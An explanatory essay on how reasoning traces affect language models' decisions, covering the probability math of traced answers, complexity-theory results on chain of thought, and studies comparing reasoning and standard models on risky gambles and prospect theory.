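# How extended reasoning changes the decisions of language models

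## How a language model reaches a choice, with and without a reasoning trace

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text. Early ones answered questions straight away. Since 2024, companies have also sold reasoning models, which generate a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Many products show the trace, or a summary of it, under a label such as "thinking". Researchers call models that answer without a trace "standard", "instruct" or "conversational" models.

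Traces brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Many of the questions people ask these models can't be checked this way, such as whether a gamble is worth taking, which applicant to hire, how to split money with a stranger, or whether one harm excuses another. Psychologists and economists have studied how humans handle such decision tasks for decades, and researchers now give the same tasks to language models, with and without a trace. The comparison matters in practice because a trace takes time and money to produce. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) also points out that a long visible deliberation invites trust, whether or not the model's judgment is better.

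### From tokens to a choice

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a prompt offers two options, A ($40 for certain) and B (a 50 percent chance of $100, otherwise nothing), and asks for a one-letter answer. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. The lists then go through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets each position use information from itself and earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and the resulting probabilities are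 called the next-token distribution.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this design, called a decoder-only transformer, which is the architecture behind GPT-style models. Standard models and reasoning models are usually both transformers, so they differ in how developers train them and in what happens between prompt and answer.

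A standard model answers without a reasoning trace. A single forward pass gives p(y | x), the probability of each answer y given the prompt x. For example, the token "A" might get 0.62, the token "B" 0.35, and the rest of the vocabulary 0.03. A researcher with access to these probabilities can see how strongly the model favors A, which has about 64 percent of the probability shared by the two valid answers. The user sees only one answer, sampled from this distribution. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. At temperature zero, the model in principle always returns the most probable token, here A, though hosted models sometimes vary even then.

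A reasoning model samples a trace r first. It produces the trace one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next forward pass. Only then does it produce the answer, from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the trace together. To get the overall probability of an answer one has to average over all the traces the model could have written:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

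Suppose that, in the earlier gamble, the model calculates in 70 percent of its traces that B is worth $50 on average against $40, and then chooses B with probability 0.95. In the other 30 percent, it focuses on the risk of leaving with nothing and chooses B with probability 0.10. The overall probability of B is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.70. In this example, the model's answer is nearly determined once it has written a trace, and most of the randomness lies in which trace it writes. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore reach opposite choices, each preceded by a confident-sounding argument.

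Researchers cannot compute the sum directly because there are too many possible traces, so they estimate it by running the model several times and counting how often it gives each answer. Kraishan drew ten answers per condition, while Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, drew three. If the true probability of B is 0.70, an estimate from ten draws has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a single item is weak evidence and findings have to come from many items pooled.

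The formula also allows for a trace that has no effect. If p(y | x, r) is the same for every r, the model would have made the same choice with any other text in place of the trace. Whether real traces are like this is an empirical question, and the formula only shows what to measure.

### Why written steps add serial computation

A reasoning trace lets a model do more steps of computation in sequence, whatever the trace is about. A forward pass has a fixed depth. A model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of processing regardless of the prompt's length, with a great deal of parallel work inside each round. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than that, each depending on the result of the one before, a single pass cannot perform them all. Writing tokens gets around this limit because the model can put an intermediate result into the text, then read it on the next pass and continue from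 there. Li and colleagues describe this as raising the cap on serial steps from the depth of the network to the number of tokens in the trace.

In a shell game with five cups, someone swaps cups n times and asks for the final order. A person would update the order after each swap, and a model with a trace can do the same in writing. Without a trace, the model has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. It can merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which takes about log n rounds instead of n. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list of swaps will still require more rounds than the layers can carry out.

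Complexity theorists describe what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates. Such circuits can perform many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. Earlier proofs had shown that transformers that answer without a reasoning trace can solve only problems in TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a trace extends this range depends on how the trace's length grows with the length n of the input.

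| Length of the trace | What a transformer can then solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot simulate every finite-state machine, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About log n tokens | Only problems solvable with logarithmic memory (the class L) | Still cannot decide whether a directed graph connects two points, if L ≠ NL |
| About n tokens | All regular languages, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive ones | Can simulate any finite-state machine, such as the tracker in the shell game |
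| Polynomially many tokens | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Can solve systems of linear equalities |

The results in the lower rows rely on a construction in which a transformer simulates t steps of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, by writing t tokens. The construction requires some idealizations, including a modified normalization step in each layer and an attention rule that averages over only selected positions.

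Short traces add even less than the second row of the table suggests. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that if every step of a trace is itself a TC⁰ computation, a trace of logarithmic length stays inside TC⁰. The proof relies on the small number of possible traces. For example, with a two-symbol alphabet and an input of about a thousand symbols, a trace of ten symbols can take only 1,024 forms. A circuit can hold a copy of each possible trace, check them all in parallel, and accept if a valid one ends in "yes". This adds two layers of gates.

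Li and colleagues analyzed transformers that do arithmetic with a constant number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. Without a trace, these models can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class that lacks the MAJORITY gate, and logarithmically many steps do not take them beyond it. With T steps, they can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Shallow models could do modular addition, which parallel circuits handle well, without a trace. The other three tasks were composing permutations (the shell game), repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit. On these, models without a trace needed great depth or failed, while models with a trace succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

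A long trace provably lets a transformer simulate a finite-state machine. In Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, the claim that a transformer cannot do so without a trace depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth and two-input gates can solve. Their claims about graph connectivity and linear equalities similarly assume that the classes NL and P do not collapse into TC⁰ or, for short traces, into L. In the constant-precision setting, the advantage of a trace does not depend on a conjecture, because the five-cup problem is known to lie outside AC⁰.

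AI systems have settled many famous conjectures within months, so in 2026 it is no longer safe to assume that one is still open. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results as of October 7, lists forty groups of papers in theoretical computer science. One proves that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory (L = RL = BPL), which leaves L versus NL open, and no title in the catalogue concerns TC⁰ versus NC¹. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that AI companies' models have also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain satisfiability problems need exponential time, and that in November they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new proof provides no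 technique for separating the traditional classes, which are the ones at issue here. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

The conjectures behind the transformer results therefore appear to remain open, though for TC⁰ versus NC¹ the evidence of this is partly indirect. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still described strong lower bounds against TC⁰ as a central open problem, and none of the autumn results above changes that. Proving the conjectures would make the limits on trace-free transformers unconditional. If the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ were refuted, there would no longer be a formal reason to think that a transformer needs a trace to follow a finite-state machine in Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, where the arithmetic may grow more precise as the input gets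 longer. The refutation would not affect the constant-precision result or the training experiments.

For the simplest decisions, like the gamble above, I think this matters less than one might hope. The gamble takes two multiplications and a comparison, which a deep network can plausibly do in one pass.

The theory is more relevant when a choice depends on a long history, such as fifty rounds of a repeated game. Even then, it proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and it doesn't specify how many tokens a real model needs before it starts to benefit. Extra steps also don't guarantee a better decision. The model reads its own trace as input, so an early mistake or irrelevant number can affect everything after it.

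### How developers train reasoning models

The first traces came from prompting. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, and the model imitated the format. The same year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect just by telling the model to think step by step. Li and colleagues note that, in work from that period, even examples with incorrect steps helped. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from writing steps at all, as the serial-computation account predicts.

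Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to write traces without being prompted to. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) were trained this way, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The model generates many traces for the same mathematics or programming problem, a program checks each final answer, and training raises the probability of the traces that led to a correct one. This changes both p(r | x) and p(y | x, r) in the formula.

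This method rewards traces that lead to correct final answers, and does not in itself reward a trace for accurately describing the model's computation. Most decision tasks have no agreed correct answer, so how a reasoning model handles a gamble or a moral dilemma largely carries over from training on other material.

Companies then made the trace adjustable. A thinking mode switches it on or off in the same trained model, and a thinking budget caps its length. In the interfaces Madur used in April 2026, Anthropic accepted a maximum number of thinking tokens, OpenAI and Google offered graded levels of effort, and the service hosting the DeepSeek and Qwen models had only an on/off switch.

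### Three ways to compare

The oldest design compares sibling models, which share a base model, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained these two differently afterwards, so a gap between their choices reflects that training as well as the trace. R1 might weigh a gamble differently from V3 even if neither wrote a trace first. For some models there is no alternative to this design, since Kraishan found that R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 rejected or ignored requests to stop thinking.

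Switching the thinking mode on and off in one model holds the weights constant, which makes it the cleaner test of the trace itself. It has problems of its own:

- "Off" is sometimes only "low". The minimum setting of Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, as Madur notes, so for that model the comparison is between minimal and low thinking.
- A model that developers trained to think first may do worse than an ordinary standard model when it has to answer at once. The comparison then overstates what a trace would add to a standard model.
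- Reasoning can slip into the visible answer. Madur's prompt asked for the verdict first and the two or three sentences of justification afterwards, an order that keeps the justification from influencing the verdict. A prompt that asks for reasons first gives the "off" condition a short trace.

The third design varies the reasoning budget and looks for a dose-response curve. Kraishan requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but how a requested ceiling affects the model depends on the provider. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed under its ceilings and stopped far short of the larger ones. R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the smallest. For GPT-5.1, the gateway converted each ceiling into an effort level, and the model used 116 to 118 tokens at all three positive ceilings. A chart of bias against requested budget would show a flat line for GPT-5.1, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence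 that more reasoning makes no difference, even though the larger budgets didn't make the model reason any longer.

Kraishan therefore logged the reasoning tokens each call used and treated that count as the dose. This is an improvement, but it brings back a confound that the budget was supposed to remove, because the experimenter sets only the maximum length and the model determines the actual length. If harder questions draw longer traces and also produce more bias, length and bias will rise together even if neither causes the other. Kraishan compared each question only with itself across settings, which controls for differences between questions but not between runs on the same question. A tight ceiling can also cut a response off before the answer, which is different from making the model think less. This happened in Kraishan's pilot, so the main study reserved extra tokens for the answer.

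Token counts are hard to compare across companies. At each provider's light setting, the models in Madur's study averaged from 33 to 2,639 reasoning tokens per call, so "with thinking" can mean anything from a sentence to several pages of reasoning.

### Judging the decision and judging the trace

Some decision tasks can be judged by expected value, the sum of a gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Option B above has an expected value of $50 and option A has one of $40, so a model that maximizes expected value takes B. Taking A can also be reasonable, since many sensible people would give up $10 on average to avoid an even chance of getting nothing. Researchers therefore also look at standards that do not assume a particular attitude to risk.

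One of these is the absence of bias, meaning a systematic shift in choices caused by a feature that should not matter. Kraishan measures it with pairs of prompts that contain the same relevant information and differ only in a manipulation, such as an arbitrary number placed before an estimate. The model answers on a scale with n options, and the score is

s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the manipulation, and k is +1 or −1 so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of humans. If the average answer on an 11-point scale moves from 5 to 7 and k is +1, the score is 0.2. A score of −0.2 means the model is just as sensitive to the irrelevant feature but moves the other way. For that reason Kraishan also reports the magnitude |s|. One caution applies to it: random variation between runs cannot cancel out in an absolute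 value, so with ten runs per condition even an unbiased model will usually score somewhat above zero.

Consistency is the degree to which choices stay the same across repeated runs, option orders, wordings and logically linked questions. Consistency across runs follows from p(y | x). If a model picks B over one alternative with probability 0.9, two independent runs agree 82 percent of the time; at 0.5 they agree half the time. Madur tests consistency across wordings by presenting the same dilemma in two phrasings and checking whether the verdict stays the same. Consistency alone does not measure the quality of a choice. A model that always picks the first option is perfectly consistent across runs, but swapping the options reverses its choice.

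Unlike these standards, which all apply to the choice, faithfulness applies to the trace. Researchers use the word in two senses. In the first, a trace is faithful if its text causally affects the choice. To test this, they edit, shorten or replace the trace and check whether the answer changes, that is, whether p(y | x, r) depends on r. In the second, a trace is faithful if it includes the factors that influenced the choice. To test this, they change the prompt instead of the trace, for example by adding a hint or altering an applicant's name. If the choice changes and the trace doesn't include the altered detail as a reason, that detail is an unverbalized factor.

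Whether a trace affects a model's choice and whether it contains the real reason for that choice are separate questions. Suppose a model leans towards option A because A comes first, and writes a trace arguing that A is safe. If those arguments are replaced with arguments for B, the model answers B, so the trace does affect the choice, but it omits the influence of the options' order. Or suppose the model has in effect settled on B within the first forward pass because B has the higher expected value, and then writes that reason in its trace. The stated reason is correct, but deleting the trace would not change the answer.

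## Gambles with stated odds or past outcomes

Most people offered a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4,000, with nothing otherwise, take the $3,000. Psychologists and economists like such gambles because the odds and payoffs are fully known, so they can compare choices with the predictions of several theories. Gambles are also a favorable case for reasoning traces in language models, because the calculation is short and the model can write it out before it answers.

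### Expected value, expected utility and prospect theory

The gamble above has an expected value of 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200, which is $200 more than the sure sum. A risk-neutral agent always takes the option with the higher expected value, so it would gamble here.

Expected utility theory still weights each payoff x_i by its probability p_i, but first replaces the payoff with its utility u(x_i), a measure of how much the outcome is worth to the person who gets it:

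EU = Σ p_i · u(x_i)

A person is risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, as when utility is the natural logarithm of total wealth. Suppose two people with this utility function choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. For someone with $1,000 in savings, the sure sum has a utility of ln 4,000 ≈ 8.29 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 · ln 5,000 + 0.2 · ln 1,000 ≈ 8.20, so they take the sure sum. For someone with $100,000, the figures are 11.542 and 11.544, so they gamble. Both people follow the same consistent rule, so turning down the gamble's higher expected value isn't a mistake in itself.

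Prospect theory tries to describe what people do, whether or not it is rational. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it and estimated its parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students. People in this theory judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, using a value curve:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^α for losses

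The median α was 0.88, which makes the curve flatten as amounts grow. The median λ was 2.25, so a loss counts for 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, a tendency known as loss aversion. People also distort probabilities, according to a weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median γ for gains was 0.61, which makes a 10 percent chance count as about 19 percent and an 80 percent chance as about 61 percent. The median γ for losses was 0.69. A gamble with a single nonzero payoff x, received with probability p, is worth V = w(p) · v(x).

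For the gamble above, v(4,000) is about 1,478 and w(0.8) is about 0.607, so the gamble is worth about 898 in value units. The sure $3,000 is worth about 1,148, so prospect theory predicts that people take the sure amount. This prediction depends mostly on the distorted probability. With the same value curve and an undistorted 80 percent, the gamble would be worth about 1,183, and the theory would predict that people choose it.

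If the gains become losses, the prediction is that people will gamble. An 80 percent chance of losing $4,000 is worth about −2,225 to them and a sure loss of $3,000 about −2,583, even though the gamble loses $200 more on average. The students mostly chose as predicted. When the probability of the gain or loss was at least 50 percent, 88 percent of their choices about gains were risk-averse and 87 percent of their choices about losses were risk-seeking.

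None of these formulas allows for a person who chooses differently on different days. Researchers therefore add a rule that turns a gap in value into a probability:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · [V(gamble) − V(sure)]))

Here β is the choice sharpness. In the worked example the gap is about −250. With β = 0.001 the person gambles 44 percent of the time, with β = 0.01 about 8 percent, and with β = 0.1 practically never. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option, whatever the gap. The size of β depends on the payoff units, so its values are comparable only within one study.

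Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the softmax step in a language model has the same form, with the scores of the tokens "A" and "B" as the values. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with a single token, which left no room for a trace, and found all twelve risk-averse. For a reasoning model, a β fitted to repeated choices reflects both this final step and the randomness in which trace the model writes. A very high β means that nearly all the traces end in the same choice.

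### Twenty models and 360 people

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of reasoning and standard models on gambles. It covers 20 models: seven treated as black boxes, seven open ones, and six intermediate training checkpoints of the open Olmo 3 family. The models and 360 people recruited in the United States all faced variations on three pairs of gambles. The table shows the version with gains, and its last column uses the 1992 median parameters.

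| Pair | Option A | Option B | Higher expected value | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | A (33.00 to 32.64) | A |
| Large stakes | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | A (4,000 to 3,500) | B |
| Small stakes | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | B (0.80 to 0.70) | A |

In the version with losses, the same numbers are amounts to lose, and each theory's prediction reverses for every pair. The two theories predict different choices only for the large-stakes and small-stakes pairs.

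Each pair appeared with gains and with losses, and either with stated odds or as a list of past payoffs. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options and used three prompts, which asked for the letter alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. This produced 324 questions per model, and they ran each one ten times at temperature 1. They recorded how often the model picked a given option on each question, then correlated these rates with the choices of a risk-neutral agent, which they call *economicus*, and with the human participants' rates.

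The models fell into two groups. The frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the risk-neutral agent at 0.86 to 1, and the standard models, which Ge and colleagues call conversational, at below 0.5. Models in the same group correlated with each other at above 0.8, and models in different groups typically at 0.6 or lower. The split held when the researchers reworded the opening of the prompt.

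Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between a frontier model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, from the standard group. The participants' correlation with the risk-neutral agent was just 0.14, but Ge and colleagues attribute this to having picked gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value, so the figure is weak evidence of how people handle risk in general.

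Swapping the order of the two options barely changed the reasoning models' choices but often changed those of the standard models. This is a clear advantage for the reasoning models, since the order of the options is irrelevant under any theory of rational choice.

The result for gains and losses is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if its choice reverses when gains become losses. A risk-neutral agent always passes this test, and a chooser with the 1992 prospect-theory parameters passes it on all three pairs. Someone who is averse to risk in both gains and losses fails on the large-stakes pair, because they choose the certain 3,500 both as a gain and as a loss. The score therefore doesn't measure immunity to framing in the usual sense, where only the description of the outcomes changes. This may partly explain why people scored closer to the reasoning models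 than to the standard ones, which surprised the researchers.

### Fitted curves and choice sharpness

Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices. It has a curve exponent σ (the α above), a weighting parameter γ, and separate sharpness values β for gains and losses. They dropped the loss-aversion parameter λ from their main analysis because, in a choice between two losses, λ and β appear only as a product, so the data cannot separate them. They capped all parameters at 1,000. The σ and γ in the table come from the questions with stated odds.

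| Chooser | σ | γ | Sharpness with stated odds (gains / losses) | Sharpness with past payoffs (gains / losses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 / 802 | 460 / 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 / 711 | 1,000 / 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 / 857 | 147 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (standard) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 / 244 | 4.81 / 23 |
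| DeepSeek-Chat (standard) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 / 149 | 11 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 / 42 | 2.61 / 14 |
| GPT-4.1 (standard) | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 39 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 / 0.01 | 7 / 7 |

With stated odds, the curve and the weighting look almost the same for people and for most models, but the sharpness differs widely. The data don't support the conclusion that reasoning models' choices reflect human attitudes to risk with less noise. For GPT-5.1, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 1.28 to 1.35 for σ and 1.14 to 1.22 for γ, and both exclude the estimates in the table.

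This can happen without an error when a model nearly always picks the higher expected value. The formulas give the risk-neutral choice on all three pairs, with gains and with losses, both for σ = 0.87 with γ = 0.81 and for σ = 1.33 with γ = 1.16. Choices on these pairs therefore can't distinguish the two sets of parameters, although one describes a mildly risk-averse value curve and the other a risk-seeking one.

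The human parameters are no more certain, as the interval for σ runs from 0.32 to 3.59. Ge and colleagues treated the participants as a single chooser, so the very low human sharpness for losses could mean either that everyone chose at random or that people were evenly split between firm, opposite preferences.

The difference in sharpness between reasoning and standard models remains. This experiment can't measure loss aversion, because none of its gambles combines a gain with a loss. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) measures it in nine models and finds a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) between 0.88 and 1.59, well below the human value of 2.25. Even so, prospect theory fitted eight of the nine models better than its rivals, in part because the models preferred the sure option when expected values were equal. Tak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*,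 also report that thinking moves choices towards expected value.

### Past outcomes instead of stated odds

Outside the laboratory, people often have to infer the odds from past outcomes, and psychologists have found that this changes their choices. Prospect theory describes people who read the odds and give rare events too much weight. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, explain that people who learn the odds from experience behave as if rare events were less likely than they are. This difference is called the description-experience gap.

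Ge and colleagues built a simpler version for language models. They replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn from the same gamble, which the model reads all at once. The model makes no earlier choices and gets no feedback, so they call the difference between its choices from odds and from lists a description-history gap.

All the frontier models chose less like the risk-neutral agent and more like the human participants when they read past outcomes instead of stated odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and large for the standard models, whose sharpness fell steeply (last column of the table). People instead chose more like the risk-neutral agent, which probably explains some of the growing resemblance between them and the reasoning models.

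Among the reasoning models, only the frontier ones behaved similarly in both formats, although Ge and colleagues' abstract makes this claim about reasoning models in general. Among the open models, nearly all the gaps between formats were large, including those of reasoning models. The sharpness of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.82 for losses.

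Part of the difficulty comes from the histories. In the near-tie, the expected values differ by 0.36, but the difference between two averages of 20 payoffs has a standard error of about 15. Which option has the higher average in a given list is therefore almost random, and a model that averaged the payoffs perfectly would often choose the option with the lower expected value. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still stayed close to the risk-neutral agent, which would be hard to explain unless the researchers calculated that agent's choices from the displayed payoffs. If they did, answering a question about a history mostly requires counting and averaging.

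That would help a model with a reasoning trace, which can add up the payoffs in writing, and the gap would then reflect arithmetic more than attitudes to risk. But many models chose more rationally after 100 payoffs than after 20, which counts against this explanation because the longer list takes more work to add up. Ge and colleagues use the same finding to rule out limited context length as the cause. It remains unclear why standard models do so much worse with histories.

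### Short and mathematical explanations

Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most standard models closer to the risk-neutral agent. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back, even though expected value is a mathematical concept. Both requests moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further from the risk-neutral agent. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made similar choices under all three prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the pattern of the standard models, and asking for a mathematical explanation noticeably changed the choices of Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think.

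Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training respond to the mathematical prompt by writing more without reasoning better. Another possible explanation is the order of the output. Models are prompted for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, but they may write the explanation first, in which case it works as a short reasoning trace. If the order differs across the three prompts, the comparison mixes the effect of the explanation's style with the effect of reasoning before the choice. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two orders.

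In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens of play money and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. Early GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt told them to explain their thinking before answering. They also came closer when they saw all the sure amounts together, which makes it easier to compare those amounts with the gamble's expected value.

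### Which training makes the difference

Ge and colleagues conclude from pairs of open models that training for mathematical reasoning appears to be a key factor in the split between the two groups. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Instruct behave like standard models, while their mathematical or thinking counterparts come close to the risk-neutral agent when the odds are stated. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think differ in the same way.

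Olmo's developers published checkpoints from every stage of training after the base model, so the stages can be compared. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, describes three stages for the Think version. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The table gives the choice sharpness that Ge and colleagues fitted after each stage for the models with 7 billion parameters.

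| Checkpoint | Stated odds (gains / losses) | Past payoffs (gains / losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 / 509 | 21.7 / 10.6 |
| Think, after DPO | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 824 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 309 / 130 | 1.41 / 0.01 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 320 / 142 | 2.86 / 0.07 |
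| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |

When the odds are stated, the difference between Think and Instruct is already present after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning adds no visible change. Ge and colleagues find no systematic effect of either later stage, DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the main source of the difference. With past outcomes instead of stated odds, however, the Think model became much sharper at the DPO stage, and the 32-billion-parameter version moved the same way, from 418 to 1,000 for gains. These results cover only two models, but they are a reason to doubt that supervised fine-tuning explains the whole difference.

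A bigger problem for the mathematical explanation is that the Instruct model was also trained on reasoning traces. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of what it cost to develop these models, reports that both versions shared the supervised stage on thinking data. According to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two other models. The Instruct version started from that checkpoint and then trained on about 2.2 million further examples that had their reasoning traces removed.

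The Instruct model had the same supervised training on reasoning traces and still ended up in the standard group, so that training is evidently not enough to move a model out of the group. The second round of examples may have overwritten the habit of maximizing expected value, or the habit may have survived but affect the model's choices only when it writes out a trace. Supervised training can also set a model's attitude to risk without mathematical training. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely.

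Suppressing the Think model's trace would help decide between these possibilities. Ge and colleagues did not do this, but Karouzos and colleagues did on other tasks, by starting the model's output with an empty trace. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on grade-school arithmetic and 32 percent on geometry, while the final answers varied as little as before. If gambles work the same way, a Think model without its trace would remain decisive but pick the option with the higher expected value less reliably. This is a guess, because Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of written answers, not of choices between A and B.

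### Few gambles, short outputs and a risk-neutral benchmark

Ge and colleagues resampled their data and found that chance variation between runs could not explain the two groups, but this check can't make up for the small number of gambles. The stated-odds results come from six decisions, two of which are nearly tied, and every gamble has at most one nonzero payoff. Some studies that use everyday vignettes find no gain from a trace.

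The experiment also capped each output at 1,024 tokens and dropped any run that didn't contain a valid choice. In Madur's moral dilemmas, some models averaged more than twice that many reasoning tokens at a light setting. If the cap applied to reasoning tokens too, the data on reasoning models leave out their longest deliberations, which may have led to different choices.

It is also uncertain whether GPT-5.1 wrote a trace. OpenAI lists "none" as the model's default reasoning effort and told developers that this setting makes it behave like a non-reasoning model. Ge and colleagues do not report which setting they used. If they kept the default, one of their best examples of a reasoning model matched the risk-neutral agent without writing a trace.

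Mikaelson and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several generations of GPT models and measured the sure amount at which each model stopped gambling. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 tokens in their task. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Newer models therefore don't need a long built-in reasoning trace to choose by expected value. However, these averages include runs in which the prompt asked for visible reasoning, so they don't show what the models do when they answer at once. Ge and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4.1, so some of the contrast they found may be a difference between generations.

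Choosing by expected value, as a risk-neutral agent does, is a sensible default for a gamble with small stakes and no information about the chooser. Larger stakes give more reason for caution, and the newer models become more cautious as stakes rise. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8 percent of the expected value for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from giving up about 5 percent to about 15, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10 to 24. All four models ran at their default reasoning settings. Ge and colleagues' largest payoff was 5,000, so their test could not have detected most of this change.

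Context can also justify caution that a risk-neutral benchmark would count as an error. In one vignette, Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to invest a teachers' pension fund, either at a guaranteed return or with an even chance of 12 percent or 2 percent a year. When the guaranteed return was 6 percent, Opus 5 calculated that the gamble would return 7 percent on average but chose the 6 percent. It explained that the fund owes its members fixed pensions and that retirees could not recover from a shortfall.

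These departures from expected value don't usually come from a failure to calculate, either. Mikaelson and colleagues used two other models to classify 13,538 responses that went against expected value. Fourteen models had written these responses, and eleven of them each stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of its responses. The stated value was rarely wrong. Older models more often let details of the scenario override the expected value, while newer ones tended to ignore the scenario. Among GPT responses that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6.

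Five of nine current models gambled more cautiously with a person's tokens than with their own. Kimi K3, for example, stopped 1.82 tokens earlier when the tokens belonged to a person. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choices in both cases.

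## Framing, anchoring and other judgment biases

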